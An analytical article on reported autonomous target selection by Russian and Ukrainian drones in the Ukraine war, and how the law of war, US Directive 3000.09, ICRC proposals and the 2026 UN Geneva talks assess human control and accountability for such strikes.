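Russia probably sent drones that could select a target and that nobody could call back. It is less certain that the fatal drone had already selected one. Ukrainian officials supplied the wreckage and interpreted the code. They have an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons and the Western chips inside them, but Nvidia's confirmation makes it unlikely that they faked the hardware.

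### From the Lancet to the V2U

The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, and the Tyuvik, a cheaper winged attack drone, are the least autonomous of the Russian systems discussed here. In the usual accounts of both, an operator chooses the target and machine vision helps the drone follow it. Once the operator has marked the target, either drone can finish the attack without a link, like a drone with target lock.

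The V2U is the first Russian drone in this group that reportedly searches for targets itself. Ukraine's military intelligence says an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer lets it fly and select targets autonomously, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the ground. Its parts include an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese components.

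Investigators can learn from the wreckage what the V2U carries and, if the memory survives, what its developers loaded onto it. They can't tell from the parts alone whether the drone selected a target on a given flight. Because the V2U has a wireless adapter, they also can't assume it has no means of communication, though such an adapter would normally be useful only over short distances.

Reports from 2025 describe V2Us flying in groups, with wings of different colours so that the drones' cameras could tell them apart. This would let the drones keep track of one another without a radio signal that Ukraine could jam. But coloured wings on a wreck are weak evidence of such coordination, because a ground crew might also paint drones to distinguish them. Even if the drones coordinated this way, a person could have chosen the target for the whole group.

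### The Molniya loses its antenna

Most public information about the Molniya's development comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash. In February 2026, while advising the defence minister, he found an unfamiliar computer in a captured Molniya. Lenta.ru reported that the computer was a module for recognising targets, though Beskrestnov did not yet know what it did on the drone. It sat between the camera and a mesh modem, a radio that can pass data through other drones, so a pilot could have been watching the video and approving the attack.

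On 1 July, Beskrestnov reported a Molniya that had attacked with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna. He had seen this setup before only on the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train its neural network. UNIAN's *Плохой знак* ("A bad sign") quotes his warning that navigation, target search and attack were all becoming autonomous. Within days, he described mass use in Zaporizhzhia and warned that drone detectors no longer helped. Detectors that rely on a drone's radio signals can't pick up a drone that doesn't transmit.

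The Russian outlet Life.ru presented the antenna-less Molniya as progress by Russia's defence industry. Its article relied on Beskrestnov's own post, so it is not independent confirmation.

By late October, Beskrestnov, now an adviser to the president, was saying that Molniyas with this technology made dozens of attacks a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. Novyny.LIVE's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно находят цели* ("Russian drones with AI find targets by themselves") reports that he also named the V2U, the Lancet and some versions of the Geran, Russia's long-range attack drone. He was talking about both navigation and target search, so his list doesn't show that all of these drones select targets. The Lancet may have gained new functions since the older accounts, or it may only use AI to navigate and follow a marked target.

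He said an operator could tell a drone to find a railway line, follow it until it detects a train, and attack the locomotive. Another drone could recognise a warehouse by its appearance and the lorries parked nearby. He also said software could detect gatherings of people and vehicles. These examples describe what the drones can do, not particular attacks.

Beskrestnov mentioned one case in which a drone launched from Crimea found and attacked Ukrainian port infrastructure by itself. A port doesn't move, so the attack alone doesn't rule out that the drone flew to programmed coordinates. A confirmed hit on a moving locomotive by a drone with no link to an operator would be much better evidence.

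He also said that Russian channels were offering money for videos of Shahed strikes, and he thought the Russians wanted the videos so they could study how the drones' visual navigation performed. This makes sense, because a drone without a link can't send back a picture of what it hit.

If Beskrestnov's count is right, outsiders should soon be able to check his account. Even 24 attacks a day would be 720 a month, and if one drone in a hundred came down intact, investigators would have about seven more computers to examine each month. An independent laboratory could then compare their code and logs.

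### Ukrainian drones sent to search

The first drone reported to have killed someone after selecting its own target may have been Ukrainian. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a New Scientist article, says a manufacturer confirmed a battlefield test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers.

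As described, the test would meet the first two requirements for proof, because nobody marked either soldier and the software selected what to attack. An order to attack everything is also easier for the software to follow than an order to attack only tanks, because it doesn't have to tell targets apart. But the public evidence is the manufacturer's statement, made two years later. Small Wars Journal calls the case the most concrete confirmation so far, "if true".

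According to Interia, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea in recent months. He said the drones had attacked fuel depots and military equipment without killing any civilians.

Fedorov's statement is stronger evidence than a company's description of its product, because he was in a position to know and was describing actual attacks. He might have exaggerated Ukraine's progress, but he had reason to be careful about admitting that machines had selected targets. His assurance about civilians is harder to assess, because if the drones had no link, somebody would have needed another drone, a satellite or witnesses on the ground to know who was near the targets.

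Other Ukrainian companies have described similar abilities without documenting a strike. X-Drone's software for finding oil-storage tanks is technically similar to the propane-tank search that investigators attribute to the Molniya. Yaroslav Azhnyuk told NPR his company's technology can be used "to choose a target autonomously". Dozens of units fly the company's Lupynis drone, but the head of its test team said humans select the targets. The software may be able to choose targets even though crews normally don't use it that way.

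Some drones may start searching for a target only when they lose contact with their operator. One expert told UNN that an operator can guide a system to the target's area, and the system then searches for and identifies the target itself, even if the link has failed. He thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because a drone flying 200 km alone might make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. But a drone that searches an area after losing its link would meet the test for choosing its own target, even if a person had flown it most of the way.

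A drone that flies itself may still depend on a person to choose its target. According to Modern Ghana, the Hornet can apparently pilot itself over occupied territory, but that ability doesn't show whether a person or the drone selects the truck it attacks. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports that one system automates 95 percent of an interception, but the operator still selects the Shahed and gives the command to strike. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed and locks on.

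A plan that was never carried out is even weaker evidence. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a report in The Atlantic about an operation whose preparations stopped in July 2026. The magazine's two unnamed sources said that jamming would not stop the drones from identifying targets, but an official in Kyiv's presidential administration said there was no such project. Even if the sources are right, the operation never began, so no drone selected a target in it.

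| Case | Did a person mark the object? | Did software select it? | Public evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, about 2024 | no | yes | manufacturer's statement | Small Wars Journal |
| V2U | reportedly not | reportedly | Ukrainian intelligence's account of the drone and its parts | International Business Times |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | probably not, though operators chose the station | possibly, before the crash | wreckage, photographs of two modules, investigators' account of the code | Meduza, The Insider |
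| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | no | yes | former minister's statement | Interia |
| Interceptor drone | yes | no | minister's description | Censor.NET |

The answers for Bakhmut and Crimea follow the manufacturer's and the former minister's accounts.

### The 2025 assessment and the later evidence

The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that both armies were using machine vision, which helps a drone recognise or follow an object in its camera image. It also found that neither army had widely deployed fully AI-enabled drones, which could carry out a mission without an operator.

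That judgement still looked sound at the end of 2025, when The New York Times wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, although some could already identify targets at the end of a flight without human help. The alleged test near Bakhmut doesn't contradict the institute either, because one test of ten drones is far from use at scale.

The Molniya is hard to place in either category. Recognising a propane tank is ordinary machine vision, but if the developers let that recognition trigger the dive, the drone can complete the mission alone. The institute's categories therefore describe the technology well but are less reliable for determining who chose the target.

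The evidence that Russia now uses such drones at scale comes mainly from Beskrestnov, who spoke of mass use in early July and counted dozens of attacks a day in October. According to Meduza, Ukraine said Russia had been testing the drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and The Insider still called the targeting system experimental in August. These accounts are compatible if a trial in one sector grew quickly. Even 100 such drones a day would be few compared with the roughly 4,000 FPV drones a day that Ukraine alone was making in 2024. But that would be far too many for a one-off experiment, and the institute's 2025 judgement would no longer hold for the Zaporizhzhia sector.

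## What do the law of war and weapons policy ask of the operator?

Under the law of war, the people who order and carry out a drone strike must aim only at military targets, verify them as far as they can, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The law doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon until impact. A pilot can therefore lawfully use target lock if he marks a military target and has good reason to think the strike won't cause disproportionate civilian harm. A Swarmer strike is easier to justify if the operator approved a particular trench than if software picked it. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to write international rules on autonomous weapons, without settling whether the rules would be binding.

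### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not a party but accepts many of the rules as customary law.

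The rule of distinction allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects but never on civilians or civilian objects. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Software that labels a vehicle "minivan" does not remove that doubt.

Even when the target is military, proportionality requires attackers to hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty sets no ratio. Destroying a truck full of ammunition may justify a risk to a passing driver that killing one soldier on a motorcycle would not.

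Article 57 requires a drone crew to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. The crew must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* adds that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates and must account for changes on the ground. Before Article 57 was adopted in 1977, lawyers had to derive such duties from custom and from a broad reading of older conventions, as Quéguiner explains in a Red Cross journal.

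### A civilian appears after the lock

Suppose a pilot locks on to a military truck, the link fails, and a second drone then films a family car pulling up beside the truck. The pilot has not broken the duty to cancel, because he can no longer cancel the attack. An artillery crew is in the same position once it has fired a shell. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that feasible precautions depend on the circumstances, information and means available at the time (text published by the World Intellectual Property Organization). Several other states made similar declarations.

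The pilot's legal responsibility depends mainly on what he knew when he locked on. If he expects jamming, he probably can't reverse the decision, so he has to consider who might arrive before impact. If civilian cars pass at random on a farm track, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 2.5 percent during a 15-second flight and just under 10 percent during a 60-second flight. On a road out of a village with one car a minute, those chances rise to 22 and 63 percent, so locking on there may be reckless even if it would be reasonable on the farm track.

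The operator also has to consider the alternatives. If the truck is near houses and a fibre-optic drone is ready and can reach it, the duty to choose the less harmful method favours that drone, because its pilot can turn it away until the last moment. If no such drone is available, the operator may have to wait until the truck reaches open country.

When the link works, the pilot must break off the attack if a civilian's arrival makes the expected civilian harm excessive relative to the military advantage, which not every arrival does. The harm will often be excessive when the target is an ordinary supply truck, because the drone crew can usually attack it again a few minutes later.

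### A soldier surrenders after the lock

The Protocol also forbids attacks on a soldier who clearly shows that he intends to surrender, provided he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. The same protection covers soldiers too badly wounded to fight. It applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, the soldier's situation.

A soldier who raises his hands at a diving drone may be surrendering, but a pixel lock can't detect that and keeps following his shape. If the pilot still has video and control, he must turn the drone away. If jamming has cut both and the drone kills the soldier, the pilot has probably not broken the rule against attacking someone who is surrendering, because he couldn't see the surrender or stop the drone.

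Group control creates a harder case, because the link may work while the operator has already switched to another drone's video, so nobody sees the raised hands. He could argue that he didn't know. A prosecutor could answer that he *should* have known, because his unit chose to have one person handle several attacks at once. The treaty does not settle how far a unit may organize its work in a way that leaves a drone's video unwatched. The prosecutor's argument is stronger if the unit had someone free to watch it.

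The outcome also depends on what the pilot locked on to. If he marked a truck and its crew then climbs out with raised hands, the truck remains a lawful target, but he may not aim at the crew. The treaty's proportionality rule mentions only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so lawyers disagree about how to weigh the likely deaths of surrendering soldiers beside the truck.

A soldier can surrender to a drone. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines. His surrender depended on people who were watching the video, understood his gestures and had time to respond.

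### One approval, several bombing passes

In a typical Swarmer mission, two bombers attack a trench one after the other. The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, which does not settle whether the two passes are one attack or two. If they are separate attacks, someone has to verify the target again before the second pass. If they are a single attack, the original approval can cover both passes, but the duty to cancel still applies between them.

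The two readings lead to similar conduct when the crew has a reconnaissance drone over the trench. The law protects any soldiers whom the first pass wounded too badly to fight. If minutes pass before the second bomber arrives, checking the video is feasible and takes almost no effort. A crew that skips this check would struggle to show that it did everything feasible. Artillery is different because shells in a salvo can land seconds apart, which leaves no time for a check.

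One approval can justify less as the group gets larger and the gap between passes gets longer. In a group of eight with seven bombers, the last bomber might attack based on a picture taken half an hour earlier. Somebody should at least look at the target again and be able to stop the remaining bombers, though the operator need not approve every release separately.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

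The best-known policy standard is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or ban autonomous weapons. It binds only the American military, but its definitions are detailed enough to classify Ukrainian drones.

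The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones. This exclusion probably applies to an FPV drone flown by hand over radio or fibre-optic cable. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The definition expressly allows software to track targets, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, so a lock-on FPV drone fits it almost exactly.

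A Swarmer strike also counts as semi-autonomous if the operator picked the trench, even though the software chose when to drop the bombs. It would be autonomous if the operator had instead given a standing order to attack any enemy position in a zone. A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, and not a general class or a particular model of tank. So the ten drones in Serhii Kupriienko's hypothetical, sent to hunt tanks in a marked area, would be an autonomous weapon system.

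As an exception for small zones, the directive also treats a homing weapon that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its users maximize the chance that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. A weapon sent to a narrow strip around a trench already on the crew's map could qualify, but one sent to a square of several hundred hectares with farms in it could not.

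Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these categories to more familiar terms. A semi-autonomous weapon roughly corresponds to having a human "in the loop". When a human is "on the loop", the weapon can select targets itself, but the human supervises it and can stop it.

An American autonomous strike weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon attacks only within the time and area its operators intended, and that it otherwise breaks off or prompts them for more input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, which an army fighting a war like Ukraine's could easily claim.

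The requirement to break off is a practical problem for lock-on drones, because a drone that loses its link and then its target can't receive new instructions from the pilot. A design that follows the directive would have to abandon the attack.

### Changes in Washington in 2026

On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive, according to a letter to the defense secretary from the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026). Gallego's office says the Pentagon had 90 days and one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego feared shorter testing and less room for human judgment.

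The deadline was 3 September. Two weeks later, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the requirement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer version.

Commanders approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April, and its chapter about the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. This is closer to a human on the loop than in the loop, but a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

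Congress may write the older wording into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, but the Pentagon would keep much the same freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

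### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC has proposed stricter rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and any that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target, the place, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them. It also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time.

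These proposals don't cover a lock-on FPV drone as long as a pilot marks the particular object, but the ordinary law of war still applies to the pilot.

Kupriienko's tank hunt would pass some of the ICRC's tests. Tanks are military by nature, and a commander could limit the drones to ten minutes in a small area without civilians. But Kupriienko also said that human intervention becomes impossible in a swarm, so the hunt would fail the test of supervision.

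If software chose which trench to bomb under a standing order, the strike would probably fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A trench is an object, but the purpose of bombing it is usually to kill the soldiers inside. The Pentagon could approve the same weapon after a review.

The ICRC is concerned that operators often don't know exactly what they have approved. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Limiting when and where the weapon can operate reduces that uncertainty, even when the software is imperfect.

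### What the Geneva talks decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts drafted possible elements of an instrument. The draft's central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so what it requires depends on the circumstances, as it does under the Pentagon's standard.

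Early in 2026, participants argued over how firm the draft should be. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some complained that it had lost previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow meaningful or context-appropriate control. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the March session.

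The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement among 128 states.

The review conference of 16–20 November then had to decide what to do with it. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). After overnight talks that ended on 21 November, states instead told the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

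Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can still block it.

Many states support new rules. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says nearly 100 states pushed for a binding treaty in Geneva. The first number is larger partly because all UN members can vote in the General Assembly, while the convention under which the Geneva talks were held has 128 parties.

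### Which strikes would meet which standard?

| Standard | Target lock on one vehicle | Swarmer strike on a trench the operator approved | Swarmer strike on any position in a zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | lawful if the pilot verified the target and weighed the risk up to impact | lawful on the same terms, with a check between passes where feasible | lawful only if whoever set the zone could rely on the software and on the absence of civilians |
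| Directive 3000.09 | semi-autonomous, no senior review | semi-autonomous, no senior review | autonomous, senior review needed, unless the zone isolates a known trench |
| ICRC's proposals | outside the special limits | outside the special limits | probably banned, because the targets are people |
| UN experts' draft, early 2026 | probably acceptable | probably acceptable | depends on the context |

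The table assumes that the operator actually exercised judgment. If he approved a vehicle after a half-second glance, the strike would still count as semi-autonomous under American policy, but he might not have verified the target as the Protocol requires. Conversely, a commander who orders area attacks with well-tested software on a tank training ground with no civilians present might comply with the Protocol even though no person saw the particular tank.

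### Ukraine and Russia

CSIS found in March 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether Ukraine has adopted one since. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Ukraine was among the states at the review conference that supported a protocol or were open to one.

The country can consistently hold that position even if it has tested drones that choose their own targets, as its former defence minister says, because a protocol could allow some of these attacks and ban others. The ICRC's limits might permit strikes on fuel depots and military equipment in Crimea, but they would rule out the reported test near Bakhmut, where drones were set to destroy everything they encountered.

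Russia has long argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. In December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The News International reports that Russia's procedural objections at the review conference forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The United States and Israel also opposed binding commitments.

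Neither country's diplomacy is good evidence of what its drone crews do. Both countries already have duties under Additional Protocol I, whatever happens to the new instrument.

### Who answers for a group strike?

Suppose a Swarmer group bombs a house where a family is sheltering. The planner drew the zone too wide, the navigator overlooked the house, the operator gave the order, and the software identified the house as an enemy position. Bomber B dropped the bombs because bomber A had a low battery.

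The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no individual is found guilty. Criminal responsibility is narrower, because a prosecutor generally has to prove that someone meant to attack civilians, or knew enough about the danger to be guilty under the applicable law. An honest mistake after careful checks is not usually a war crime. A commander can also be liable if he knew, or had reason to know, that his crews were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them.

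In this example, each crew member could blame someone else, and all three could blame the software. Human Rights Watch and its partners call this danger an erosion of accountability. Kupriienko says that whoever assigns the task must make sure no civilians are in the area. That rule is clear, but it is fair only if that person knows how the software behaves and has a recent picture of the area. If Swarmer had concealed a known fault, it would make little sense to blame only the operator.

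The switch from bomber A to bomber B probably changes nothing legally, because the crew approved an attack by the group. The choice of the house matters far more. Investigators would need the marked zone, the video, the software's classifications and the time of each order to establish who made that choice.

At a US congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, asked whether anyone could audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. An army also needs people to do the auditing, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme on civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, according to Military Times.

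### Does human control protect civilians?

Drone pilots in this war have deliberately attacked civilians while watching them on live video. In May 2025, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks in Kherson, which had killed almost 150 civilians since July 2024, amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The victims included people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and drones also hit ambulances. In October 2025, the commission extended its findings to parts of the Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions. It also looked into Russian allegations against Ukrainian drone crews, but couldn't reach a conclusion without access to the areas concerned.

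These pilots had more control than the operator of any system in the table, yet they used their cameras to chase civilians rather than spare them. A sceptic of new limits on autonomy could add that software trained to attack only tanks would have ignored a cyclist. This is a serious point, but it assumes that the software recognises tanks reliably and that the army doesn't also train it to recognise civilian cars as targets.

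Supporters of human control can reply that it still establishes who is responsible. The commission could infer intent partly because the pilots saw their victims in real time. If software had picked the same cyclists by mistake, investigators would have found it much harder to prove that anyone meant to kill them. Human control also allows a pilot to show restraint, as in the case of the Russian soldier near Bakhmut. A pilot can disobey a criminal order or call off an attack on someone whose behaviour the software's developers never anticipated.

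The reply is convincing about responsibility but less so about how many civilians die. Nobody has published comparable rates of civilian harm for hand-flown drones, drones with target lock and drones that choose their own targets. A careful crew using target lock can put bystanders at less risk than a tired pilot flying by hand, and a crew that wants to kill civilians can do so with either kind of drone.

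Requiring human approval also doesn't make an unlawful target lawful. Operators reportedly sent the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia to find propane tanks at a particular petrol station. Under the Pentagon's definitions, those tanks might count as a specific target group that people had selected, so the drone might be only semi-autonomous. But unless the station was serving a military purpose, people had chosen a civilian object before the drone took off.
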